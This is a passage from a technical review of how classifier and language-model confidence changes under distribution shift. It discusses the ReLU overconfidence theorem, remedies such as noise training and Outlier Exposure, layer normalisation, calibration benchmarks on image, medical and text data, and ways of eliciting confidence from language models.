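One remedy is to include noise images in training. In the simpler of two versions, half of each training batch is ordinary labelled images and half is noise. The loss penalises the highest class probability on each noise image, which pushes the model towards giving every class equal probability. The second, worst-case version first searches near each noise image for a variant on which the model is especially confident, then penalises the model's confidence on that variant instead.

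Both versions brought the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on noise down to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. Only the worst-case version also worked on optimised noise. Neither harmed accuracy, which stayed between 91% and 92%. Confidence on images of house numbers fell sharply too, although the network had seen none in training.

Confidence hardly changed on CIFAR-100 or on photographs of classrooms. Both sets of images have much the same visual structure as the training images, and Hein and colleagues observed that confidence was harder to reduce when the structure was similar. X-rays from a new hospital resemble those from the old hospital far more than they resemble noise, so the remedy does least in the cases where a forecast of accuracy would be most useful.

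The theorem still applies because the network still consists of ReLUs. After worst-case training, the median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for the CIFAR-10 network, but stayed at 9.9 for a network trained on CIFAR-100.

Training on real pictures works better than training on noise for recognising other real pictures. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, tested Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to give every class equal probability on a large collection of unrelated images. They set a threshold that 95% of familiar images passed, then counted how many unfamiliar ones also passed. For CIFAR-10, averaged over six sets of unfamiliar images, 51.1% passed after ordinary training and 11.7% after Outlier Exposure. But when they tested noise multiplied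 by 10,000, 100% passed after either kind of training.

Rashid and colleagues solved the problem of overconfidence far from the training data by changing the architecture. They added an extra class for unfamiliar inputs and computed its logit from the squares of the network's internal features, with positive weights. The ordinary logits grow only in proportion to the features, so the extra logit exceeds them when the features become very large. They proved that confidence in an ordinary class can then never approach 100% along a ray. In the same two tests, 6.0% of the unfamiliar images and none of the multiplied noise passed. Bayesian methods, which average over many plausible settings of the weights, are another approach.

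### Normalisation layers and transformers

Many modern networks, including most transformers, are not piecewise linear, because they contain layer normalisation. This operation subtracts the mean from the internal values computed for one input, then divides the results by the standard deviation of those values. The values 1, 2, 3 and the values 10, 20, 30 both become −1.22, 0, 1.22. Multiplying every value by ten therefore has no effect on later layers.

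Rashid and colleagues point out that layer normalisation keeps a network's logits bounded, so confidence cannot approach 100% in the way the ReLU theorem describes. Batch normalisation does not bound them, because once the network is trained it rescales by fixed numbers computed from the training data, so inputs far from that data remain far from it.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) analyses infinitely wide networks trained to predict a number by minimising squared error. Without layer normalisation, the expected output grows without limit far from the data for some training sets. With a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network, it stays bounded for every training set. Small real networks behaved similarly, as those without layer normalisation continued the local trend at the edge of the data in a straight line, while those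 with it soon levelled off. The proof relies on how such networks train, and the paper also shows that no single bound covers all the normalised networks that fit a training set equally well.

Layer normalisation stops confidence from growing indefinitely along a ray, but confidence may still level off at a value that is far too high, because bounded logits can still be large. In a two-class problem, a gap of 9 between the logits already means 99.99% confidence.

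Attention, the operation by which transformers combine pieces of their input, may also lead them to give the same prediction for all extremely unusual inputs. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) analyses transformers that classify a row of a table by comparing it with labelled rows supplied at the same time. Attention takes a weighted average of the labelled rows, with more weight on similar ones. If a new row is so unusual that no labelled row is noticeably more similar to it than any other, the weights even out, so all such rows receive the same prediction. The argument does not imply that this prediction has low confidence. It also covers only a single attention layer and holds only in the extreme limit. The paper's main theorem, which relies on this effect, did not apply to the shifts in any of the ten benchmark datasets on which Nguyen and colleagues checked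 its condition.

Language models receive tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so nobody can multiply their input by α. Layer normalisation plays a different role in them. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in models of up to 7 billion parameters, certain neurons in the last layer add a large component that has almost no direct effect on the logits. This component lengthens the internal vector, so the final layer normalisation shrinks everything else in it, and the logits move closer together. The most likely next token usually stays the same, but the model's confidence in it falls. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that this mechanism is absent from versions of GPT-2 without layer normalisation, which confirms the role of normalisation.

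A second group of neurons moves the prediction towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in text. Stolfo and colleagues report that models fall back on these frequencies when they are very uncertain. Models learn both mechanisms from familiar kinds of text, so we can't infer from their existence how well they work on unfamiliar kinds.

### Why confidence often falls on unfamiliar images

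In Hein and colleagues' table, every unfamiliar dataset except the optimised noise received lower average confidence than the CIFAR-10 test images. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already used this tendency to detect unfamiliar inputs. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) investigated why this approach works as well as it does. Across datasets and architectures, softmax confidence separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 75% to 99%. Methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs typically improved the AUROC by only 1 to 5 points.

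Their explanation starts with the last layer. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, the feature vector z. The last layer compares z with one weight vector w for each class:

logit = length of w × length of z × cos(angle between w and z).

Confidence can fall because z is shorter or because it points less clearly towards any one class. Pearce and colleagues argue that unfamiliar images tend to cause both. Training teaches the network to detect features that distinguish its classes, such as wheels or ears. An unrelated image contains few of these features, so z is short, and rarely contains them in a usual combination, so z points in an unusual direction.

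With ten classes and evenly spread weight vectors of length 1, Pearce and colleagues' simplified formula gives

confidence = 1 / (1 + 9 × exp(−L × (1/9 + c))),

where L is the length of z and c is the cosine for the best-matching class. A familiar image with L = 10 and c = 1 gets 99.99%. Halving L lowers the confidence to 96.6%, and also reducing c to 0.6 lowers it to 79.5%.

Pearce and colleagues tested the filtering idea by training a network on handwritten digits reduced to 9-by-9-pixel black-and-white grids. They then fed it more than 100 million random grids and collected those it classified with the highest confidence. These grids were noisy, but all contained features resembling parts of digits. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports that, after ordinary training, the feature vectors of unfamiliar images are shorter than those of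 familiar ones.

The arrangement of the class weight vectors also affects how easily unfamiliar inputs can be detected. Pearce and colleagues fixed these vectors in several patterns, trained the rest of a network to recognise three digits and tested it on pictures of clothing. Accuracy on digits was about 99.5% with every pattern. Clothing was easy to detect only when the vectors were evenly spread or when the network had learned their positions.

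These results are compatible with the ReLU theorem because they concern a different kind of distance from the training data. The theorem covers multiplying an image by α, which keeps its pattern and makes every feature stronger. A picture of another subject has ordinary brightness but a different pattern, so its features are weaker. Pearce and colleagues suggest that diagrams with two input dimensions have misled people about outliers. Magnifying an example is the most obvious way to create an outlier in such a diagram, and a two-dimensional input has little pattern to filter.

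A model can be less confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones and still be highly confident. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) found that ordinary training keeps lengthening the vector of logits for both kinds of image. In the formula above, doubling L for every image would raise confidence on the unfamiliar image from 79.5% to 99.3%. The familiar image would still rank higher, so AUROC would not reveal the change.

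Pearce and colleagues also investigated why detection fails. They trained a network on each of five image datasets and tested it on the other four. A softmax-based score had an average AUROC of 88.4%, while a score that measures how densely the training images fill the surrounding part of feature space averaged 92.6%. They attributed the 4.2-point difference to softmax extrapolation, in which unfamiliar images land in high-confidence regions away from the training data. The difference includes cases where the training classes overlap, which gives some familiar images low confidence.

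The remaining 7.4 points were attributed to feature overlap, where a familiar and an unfamiliar image produce nearly the same feature vector. Overlap accounted for 0.5 points for the network trained on digits and 17.5 points for the one trained on CIFAR-100. These estimates assume that the density score is good, and any weakness in it would count as overlap. But if the diagnosis is right, no adjustment to the softmax can fix most of these failures, because the earlier layers have already discarded the difference between the images.

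In a second experiment, which used networks pretrained on ImageNet, the overlap almost vanished and the softmax-based score averaged 99.5%. Pearce and colleagues attribute this to the pretraining, but the second experiment also used different datasets, including satellite images, flowers and pets, which may be easier to tell apart. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the gain came from pretraining.

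### Drift towards the best constant guess

Falling confidence may be part of a more general pattern. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) propose that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's output often moves towards the best guess that ignores the input. For a classifier, that guess gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, so each of ten equally common classes gets 10%.

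Researchers tested whether a network's outputs move closer to the best constant guess as its inputs become less like the training data. They used image and text datasets and several kinds of network. To measure how much each shifted dataset differed from the training data, they trained a separate small model to tell the two apart and recorded how well it did. In general, the more a dataset differed, the closer the original network's outputs were to the best constant guess. This held for blurred faces, sketches of ImageNet objects and Amazon reviews by new users, although for the reviews they kept only those that the original network had misclassified.

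Kang and colleagues propose a mechanism close to Pearce and colleagues' filter. In a trained network, each layer's weights respond mainly to a small set of directions in feature space. Features of familiar inputs lie largely in those directions. Features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside them and shrink from layer to layer, so the biases dominate the output by the last layers. When Kang and colleagues set the features at a late layer to zero, leaving only the biases, the output closely matched the best constant guess.

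Some of the networks predicted a number together with a measure of its uncertainty, and that uncertainty increased with the shift. Outputs that merely shrank towards zero would not produce this increase, although shrinking logits alone could explain why a classifier's probabilities even out. Features also shrank in networks with batch or layer normalisation. Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis covers ReLU networks with inputs of limited length, so it does not conflict with Hein and colleagues' theorem about inputs of unlimited length.

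Some unfamiliar inputs did not move the output toward the constant guess. Digit images altered to fool the classifier produced larger features than normal images did, and outputs further from the constant guess. A network that estimated age from face photographs drifted as expected when the images were blurred, but it predicted higher ages when the researchers added speckled noise, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore contain a strong version of a feature the network uses, which moves the output away from the constant guess. Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet characterise when the drift occurs or how far it goes.

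When a network's predictions move toward the best constant answer on unfamiliar inputs, a designer can choose the training objective so that this answer is a cautious one. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action, with 1 point for a right answer, minus 4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class scores an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so the best constant choice is to abstain. As the test images became less like the training images, the network abstained more often and its advantage over a standard classifier that always answered grew. The experiment did not include a standard classifier that abstains below a confidence threshold set on source data, so it does not show that predicting rewards works better than thresholding softmax confidence.

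### How far confidence falls compared with accuracy

Confidence can be used to forecast accuracy only if it falls by the right amount. Pearce and colleagues state that no conclusions about calibration follow from their results. Kang and colleagues measured how far predictions were from a constant guess, not the gap between confidence and accuracy.

Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 94.9% and an accuracy of 91.1% on CIFAR-10 test images. If a tenth of the images it received showed house numbers instead, and we counted its predictions on those as errors, its accuracy would fall by 9.1 points to 82.0%. Its average confidence would fall by only 1.5 points to 93.4%, because its average confidence on house numbers is still 80%.

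Worst-case noise training would make the forecast much better in this case. Average confidence would fall to about 88%, compared with an accuracy of 82.4%. But if the extra images came from CIFAR-100 instead, average confidence would be 93.0% for the same accuracy.

Confidence can also change while accuracy stays the same. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying an image by a positive number multiplies every logit by the same number. This is equivalent to changing the temperature, which changes the confidence but not the answers. Halving the brightness is equivalent to a temperature of 2, which lowered the confidence in the blood-cell example from 84.4% to 62.9%. If brightness does not affect the true labels, the lower confidence on darkened images would lead us to forecast a fall in accuracy that does not happen. Real networks usually have biases, so the effect will be less exact,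 but the VGG-16 example shows a similar change in confidence.

If a model's output reaches the best constant guess, its confidence can again match its accuracy. For example, a classifier that gives each of ten equally common classes 10% will be about 10% accurate, provided that the classes remain equally common in the target data. Before that point, nothing in the mechanism makes confidence match accuracy, because confidence depends on how much the features have shrunk, while accuracy depends on whether the remaining features still indicate the right class.

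The constant guess can be confident. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) compares networks whose outputs diverge far from the data with networks whose outputs converge on a constant. It calls the second kind in some respect more dangerous, because a plausible constant arouses less suspicion than an extreme value. With balanced classes, a classifier's constant guess has low confidence and would probably attract attention. But if 80% of a tumour classifier's training images were normal, it would drift towards predicting "normal" with 80% confidence on very strange images. Like the earlier classifier, it would label all of these images "normal", and its confidence would imply 80% accuracy however many of them showed tumours.

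## What has been measured in image and text classifiers

Researchers who have labels for the shifted data can measure the gap between confidence and accuracy. Many of them use corruption benchmarks, in which software applies noise, blur, fog or compression to the test images of a standard dataset, usually at five strengths. The original labels still apply, so the images don't need relabeling. But hospitals and cameras rarely produce shifts of exactly this kind.

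### The 2019 comparison

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was an early large comparison across images, text and advertising data. The researchers applied 16 corruptions at five strengths to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, producing 80 shifted versions of each. The advertising data came from the company Criteo and contained 37 million records for predicting clicks on adverts. The researchers shifted this data by replacing a growing share of the categorical entries with random ones.

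They compared plain softmax confidence with several alternatives, including temperature scaling fitted on source validation data, dropout, and an ensemble. Dropout switches off random parts of the network on each of many passes and averages the predictions. The ensemble averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of four methods. The upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of the shifted datasets exceeded.

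| Shifted data | Plain softmax | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 12.7% | 4.9% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 28.8% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet, median | 10.2% | 7.2% | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 16.4% | 12.9% | 10.9% | 5.3% |
| Criteo, median | 9.7% | 11.3% | 8.5% | 10.0% |
| Criteo, upper quartile | 13.5% | 14.9% | 11.6% | 14.1% |

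Calibration got worse with every method as the shift grew. Temperature scaling lost much, but not all, of its benefit on images. On CIFAR-10, it cut the median expected calibration error (ECE) by 61% and the upper quartile by 38%. On the advertising data, calibration was worse with temperature scaling than without it.

Ensembles performed best under shift on the image data, for reasons related to disagreement between their members. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the gain. A single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated under medium and strong shift, so the extra computing capacity does not explain the gain. On the advertising data, ensembles ranked the records best at most levels of shift, but dropout had a lower ECE.

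In the text experiment, Ovadia and colleagues trained a classifier on messages from ten newsgroups, where it reached 95.5% accuracy, then gave it messages from ten others. None of the new messages belonged to a class in the training data, so the experiment could test only whether uncertainty rose, not whether confidence predicted accuracy. Temperature scaling raised uncertainty little, and only ensembles were consistently more uncertain on the new messages. In a similar test on DNA sequences, which mixed ten classes of bacteria from the training data with sixty new ones, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct, even with the best method.

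### Newer architectures

Most of the image networks in that comparison were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole image. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured 180 image models from 16 families, including designs without convolutions. Two of the non-convolutional designs, the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated. Their calibration also worsened more slowly on corrupted images, both before and after temperature scaling.

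Within most model families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary ImageNet images but better calibrated under strong corruption. The amount of pretraining data made no consistent difference. When one ResNet (a common convolutional design) was pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, its ECE after temperature scaling was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%. Minderer and colleagues therefore suspected that architecture was a major cause of differences in calibration.

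They also found that the models with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet remained the best on several natural shifts. Ovadia and colleagues had concluded that good calibration on source data usually does not carry over to shifted data, but they compared ways of obtaining confidence from much the same network, whereas the later study compared different networks. Models can also keep their ranking while their calibration worsens, so the best-calibrated model on ImageNet may still be the best calibrated on corrupted images even if its ECE has doubled.

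Minderer and colleagues warned that ECE can mislead in such comparisons. When a group contains few answers, its measured accuracy differs from its confidence by chance, and ECE counts that difference as miscalibration. The effect is largest when accuracy is near 50%, and shift often brings accuracy close to that level. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 7,500 answers, all with 50% confidence. Its measured ECE would average about 4.6% with 100 groups of equal size and about 1.8% with 15. In one set of ResNets, changing the number of groups reversed the relationship between accuracy and ECE.

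### Underconfident models under shift

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, repeated the exercise with three newer models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, and three older ones, ResNet-50, ViT and Swin Transformer. They tested the models on ImageNet, 95 corrupted versions of it and two natural variants, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 new photographs gathered by the original procedure. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that its makers selected because a ResNet-50 got them wrong, which puts that model at a disadvantage.

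On ordinary ImageNet images, the newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an expected calibration error of 9.4%, while ViT had 81.8% and 3.8%. The newer models were underconfident, unlike the older ones.

The order changed under shift. On ImageNet-V2, ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points for the newer models and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones. On corrupted images, the newer models' ECE fell as the corruption got stronger, even though their accuracy also fell. On ImageNet-A, their ECE was roughly stable, and ConvNeXt's fell slightly, while the older models' calibration got much worse.

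According to Hekler and colleagues, the shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in every model. An older model that began overconfident became more so, while a newer one began underconfident and the shift cancelled part of that underconfidence. The newer models' improved calibration therefore doesn't show that they can detect unfamiliar inputs.

In a made-up example, a model has 86% accuracy and 77% average confidence on familiar images. Whenever a shift lowers its accuracy by ten points, its average confidence falls by only six. The last two columns show the same model after recalibration on familiar images, assuming for simplicity that this adds nine points to its average confidence with or without a shift.

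| Images | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap | Recalibrated confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 86% | 77% | −9 | 86% | 0 |
| Mild shift | 76% | 71% | −5 | 80% | +4 |
| Moderate shift | 66% | 65% | −1 | 74% | +8 |
| Strong shift | 51% | 56% | +5 | 65% | +14 |

Under the moderate shift, the original model's average confidence nearly matches its accuracy, but only because the shift happens to be the right size to cancel the model's initial error. From the first row to the last, accuracy falls by 35 points and confidence by 21, with or without recalibration. Someone with only unlabelled images cannot tell which row describes their data.

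The ImageNet-V2 figures fit this account. If a model is underconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals the gap between accuracy and average confidence, so a fall of 2.2 to 3.7 points means confidence rose by that much relative to accuracy. The older models' ECE rose by a similar amount, 1.6 to 5.1 points. On this dataset, much of the contrast between the generations comes from their calibration before the shift.

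Cancellation is only part of the explanation. Hekler and colleagues also found that, across the shifts as a group, newer models moved less towards overconfidence than older ones. ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe shift, so its average confidence would still have underestimated its accuracy.

The cause of the initial underconfidence is unknown. Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data and training techniques as candidates but do not separate their effects. Large-scale pretraining cannot be enough to cause it, because their ViT, one of the older models, was also pretrained on a large version of ImageNet.

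### Recalibrating on source data

The table also suggests when temperature scaling fitted on source data will help. A model that is overconfident on source data needs a temperature above 1, which lowers its confidence. If a shift makes the model more overconfident, this correction is still in the right direction but too small. An underconfident model needs a temperature below 1, which raises its confidence and removes the underconfidence that would have offset some of the shift's effect.

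Hekler and colleagues' results largely follow this pattern. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on familiar images from 9.4% to 1.6%. It also helped on ImageNet-V2 but worsened calibration on ImageNet-A. It worsened EVA's calibration even on ImageNet-V2, and raised its ECE by 1.8 points at the fourth level of corruption and 3.4 points at the fifth. ResNet-50 and ViT benefited on both ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. Recalibration had little effect on Swin Transformer in any test. More flexible methods beat temperature scaling on familiar images, but their advantage shrank as the shift grew, and they sometimes did worse.

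*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares nine ways of training a classifier. One is mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels and so discourages extreme confidence. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ordinary training gave an ECE of 23.5% and mixup 14.8%. After temperature scaling on the same familiar data, the figures were 17.2% and 17.8%. The loss of mixup's advantage suggests that it came mainly from lower confidence everywhere. Temperature scaling made calibration on these images worse for six of the nine training methods.

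Temperature scaling also raised the ordinary network's expected calibration error from 25.8% to 36.2% on a corrupted version of Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. A fitted temperature below 1 would explain this result, and perhaps also the one on Ovadia and colleagues' advertising data.

Adapting a pretrained model can make it underconfident on some classes and overconfident on others. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class, so a user can add new classes by naming them. Prompt tuning adapts CLIP to a task by learning a few extra inputs, typically artificial words in the description, without changing the original weights. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues tuned CLIP on some of the classes in each of eleven datasets, then tested it on both those classes and the rest.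 It became underconfident on the tuned classes and overconfident on the new ones. With the tuning method CoOp, average ECE was 6.4% on tuned classes and 12.5% on new ones, compared with 3.6% and 4.4% for the original CLIP.

With a second tuning method, MaPLe, temperature scaling again helped on tuned classes and hurt on new ones. ECE fell from 3.2% to 2.9% on tuned classes and rose from 5.8% to 7.3% on new ones. But with CoOp, scaling helped on both. Sharifdeen and colleagues also report slightly different accuracies with and without scaling, although scaling cannot change accuracy. The figures probably come from separate training runs, so small differences between them mean little.

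### Natural shifts

Corruption benchmarks can be a poor guide to natural shifts. Zhang and colleagues compared nine training methods, including AugMix, which trains on heavily altered versions of the images. On corrupted CIFAR-10, AugMix had the highest accuracy, 82.5%, and an ECE less than half that of ordinary training. On tissue images from a new hospital, it had an accuracy of 71.0% and an ECE of 17.0%, both worse than ordinary training.

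The next table shows how Zhang and colleagues' ordinarily trained networks fared on four shifts that did not come from corruption software.

| Shift | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 86.8% | 12.2% | 6.2% |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 77.5% | 15.0% | 3.6% |
| Satellite images from other times and regions | 52.3% | 41.9% | 5.7% |
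| Household objects in a new visual style | 34.2% | 36.5% | 15.1% |

For the satellite images, average confidence may have been as high as 94%, although barely half the answers were right. Temperature scaling helped in all four cases, and in three of them the remaining error was modest. These results look better than those on corrupted images, perhaps partly because of the choice of validation data. In a related experiment on the wildlife cameras, accuracy was 60% to 64% on the validation images and 72% to 77% on the test images. If the validation images were harder, a temperature fitted on them would already reflect some difficulty that the training images lacked.

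For the household objects, the networks were trained on images in three visual styles, such as clip art and photographs, and tested on a fourth. Temperature scaling reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 18.6% to 3.1% on the familiar styles, but calibration error on the new style was still 15.1% after the same procedure.

The most encouraging figures are for CLIP. Sharifdeen and colleagues tested a version tuned with MaPLe on four natural variants of ImageNet, and its ECE stayed between 2.5% and 3.9%. Its accuracy was 53.4% on sketches of ImageNet objects, compared with 76.7% on ordinary photographs. Average confidence can differ from accuracy by no more than the ECE, so confidence must have fallen by at least 17 points while accuracy fell by 23. The model was well calibrated on both the photographs and the sketches, so cancellation cannot explain this. Yet the same tuning method had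 an ECE of 11% to 12% on new classes of aircraft, flowers, textures and satellite images, which testing only on variants of ImageNet would not have revealed.

### Medical images

Hekler and colleagues also fine-tuned ConvNeXt, BEiT, ViT and ResNet on four medical tasks, using breast ultrasound images, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and retinal scans. The datasets ranged from 780 ultrasound images to 109,309 retinal scans. The two convolutional models, ConvNeXt and ResNet, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on every task. On ImageNet, by contrast, Minderer and colleagues had found non-convolutional models among the best, so a hospital cannot choose an architecture from ImageNet results alone.

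Recalibration also worked less well on three of the tasks than on ordinary photographs, but about as well on the skin lesions. Temperature scaling was the most reliable method, whereas more flexible corrections had been better on ImageNet. Some of the medical validation sets were small, which may have favoured temperature scaling because it fits only one number.

Hekler and colleagues then simulated shift in the skin lesion images with 15 corruptions, including some that occur in clinics, such as black corners or writing on the image. This time ECE rose with the error rate in all four models, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE, and BEiT's rose the least. Because the architectures were the same, they attribute the robustness on ImageNet to training, particularly pretraining on huge numbers of similar images.

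Zhang and colleagues also found worse calibration at a new hospital after fine-tuning three pretrained transformers on tissue images. ECE rose from 6.7% on the validation images to 16.3% on the new hospital's images for ViT, from 4.7% to 16.0% for Swin Transformer and from 10.7% to 18.3% for DeiT. The improvement under shift that Hekler and colleagues found on ImageNet therefore does not hold for all pretrained or recent models, and the medical experiments are the better guide to calibration at a new hospital.

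### Text classifiers

There are fewer measurements on text. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) used Llama3-8B, an open language model from 2024, as a classifier that picks one of several listed answers, which is a simpler case than a model that writes its own. They fine-tuned it on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tested it on three other question sets. The last column adds ECE to accuracy, which gives the highest average confidence the model could have had.

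| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | Upper limit on average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (familiar) | 92.8% | 6.5% | 99% |
| SciQ (science) | 92.4% | 6.7% | 99% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 79.8% | 18.3% | 98% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 72.1% | 25.4% | 97% |

If the model was overconfident at every level, as is typical after such fine-tuning, its average confidence was at these limits. In that case, its average confidence fell by about two points from the first row to the last, while accuracy fell by 21. Subtracting the 6.5 points of overconfidence measured on ARC-Easy would still predict about 91% accuracy on CommonsenseQA, which is 19 points too high.

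When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ARC-Challenge itself, its expected calibration error (ECE) on that set was still 17.2%, only one percentage point lower than after fine-tuning on ARC-Easy. For SciQ the difference was 0.3 points. Most of the extra error on ARC-Challenge thus came from questions that were harder for the model, and its confidence barely fell on them. Unfamiliarity may therefore not be the main problem.

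### Training for calibration under shift

Xie and colleagues observed that calibration was best early in training and then worsened while accuracy improved only slightly. Their method saves a copy of the model from that early stage and penalises the final model for moving too far from the copy's predictions. It also uses the copy's internal features to set a cautious target for each training example. The method reduced ECE from 6.5% to 1.7% on ARC-Easy and from 25.4% to 12.5% on CommonsenseQA, though the CommonsenseQA figure is still about seven times the one for the familiar ARC-Easy questions.

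Zhang and colleagues' own method removes fine detail from some training images, on the theory that networks rely too much on such detail and that shifts mostly alter it. This filtering alone made a network underconfident, with an ECE of 11.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 9.8% on corrupted ones. The full method therefore also adjusts any training step that would worsen calibration on the ordinary training images. With this adjustment, ECE fell to 0.7% on ordinary images and 6.8% on corrupted ones.

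Low error on both sets is better evidence than low error on the corrupted set alone, because it limits how much cancellation can have contributed. With the full method, accuracy fell by 20 points, and average confidence must have fallen by at least 12. On tissue images from the new hospital, the method had an ECE of 2.4%, compared with 12.2% for ordinary training. Mixup, a much simpler technique, achieved most of that improvement, with an ECE of 2.6%.

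## Whether language models know when they are likely to be wrong

An image classifier outputs one confidence with each answer, but a language model that writes its own answer outputs a probability for every token. None of these is the probability that the whole answer is right, so anyone who wants a single confidence has to construct one. Different methods can give very different figures for the same answer.

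### Four ways to obtain a confidence

One way to measure a language model's confidence is to use the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. If the model chooses among options labelled A to D, the answer is a single token, and its probability works like softmax confidence. For longer answers, researchers usually take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that length alone does not lower the result. Two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 40% give √(0.9 × 0.4) = 60%. These probabilities depend on wording as well as content. A model that always names the right president but varies between "Washington" and "George Washington" will split its probability between the two. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) cite this ambiguity in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* as a reason to label the options with letters. A new task with many acceptable phrasings could lower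 token probabilities without making the answers worse.

Another method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, for example from 0 to 100. The model generates this number as text, so it may reflect little more than a tendency to write high numbers. This tendency is hard to notice on tasks where the model is usually right, because high confidence is usually justified there.

A variant called P(True) measures the probability a model assigns to the token "True" when asked whether a proposed answer to a question is correct. Models tend to affirm any answer shown to them, which inflates this probability. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) corrected for this by comparing an answer's P(True) with that of several alternative answers. For Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model, the correction cut the expected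 calibration error (ECE) on 2,000 questions from 16.1% to 6.5%. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 17.0%.

Agreement, also called self-consistency, measures confidence by asking a model the same question many times and taking the share of answers that match, so the model doesn't have to assess itself. This method can detect uncertainty when an unfamiliar question produces scattered guesses, but not when the model misreads the question the same way every time. If 95 of 100 answers repeat one misconception, the confidence is 95% even though the answer is wrong.

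A self-forecast is a model's estimate of whether it will succeed, or has succeeded, at a task. Before the attempt, the model can use only the task description. Afterwards, it can also use the attempt, but it may rate its own flawed solution as correct.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* compares three of these signals across nine open reasoning models and five datasets of maths problems and factual questions.

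| Signal | ECE, maths | ECE, factual questions | AUROC, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 10.2% | 29.3% | 65.5% |
| Stated confidence | 13.5% | 40.1% | 63.5% |
| Agreement among 100 answers | 3.7% | 14.4% | 83.6% |

Agreement did best on every measure, but it requires a hundred answers to each question. The calibration error of the other two signals rose substantially as accuracy fell. Much of their apparent calibration on easier tasks therefore came from high confidence coinciding with high accuracy.

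### What counts as an unfamiliar task

The source distribution is a known dataset for most image classifiers, but it is often secret for large language models. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of how OpenAI built the training data. It did disclose that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, had entered the data by accident, and that OpenAI had deliberately included some of the training problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. An outsider who gave GPT-4 a new test could not have known how much of it resembled the training data. Questions about events after September 2021, when most of the pretraining data ended, were a rare case of material that was clearly new to the model.

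Researchers usually define shift relative to a known dataset, the one on which they fitted or trained the confidence estimate. For example, applying a temperature fitted on trivia to arithmetic counts as a shift, even if the model saw plenty of both in pretraining. Such experiments test whether a correction transfers to a new dataset, but they are weaker evidence about material that was absent from pretraining.

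A harder task can differ from a task of another kind, because a harder maths test may contain the same kinds of problem as an easier one, with a larger share of hard ones. As with the younger and older patients' images, the model's average confidence will then still match its accuracy if the two match on the easy and the hard problems separately, but not if the model gives every problem the same confidence.

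The relation between confidence and accuracy can change with the kind of task. Low token probability may indicate ignorance in a trivia answer, but in a computer program it may only mean that many variable names would work. Most experiments change the difficulty and the kind of task together, so a rise in calibration error does not by itself show that unfamiliarity caused it.

### Self-knowledge and its transfer

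Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on many multiple-choice tests when the options were labelled with letters. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration became much worse.

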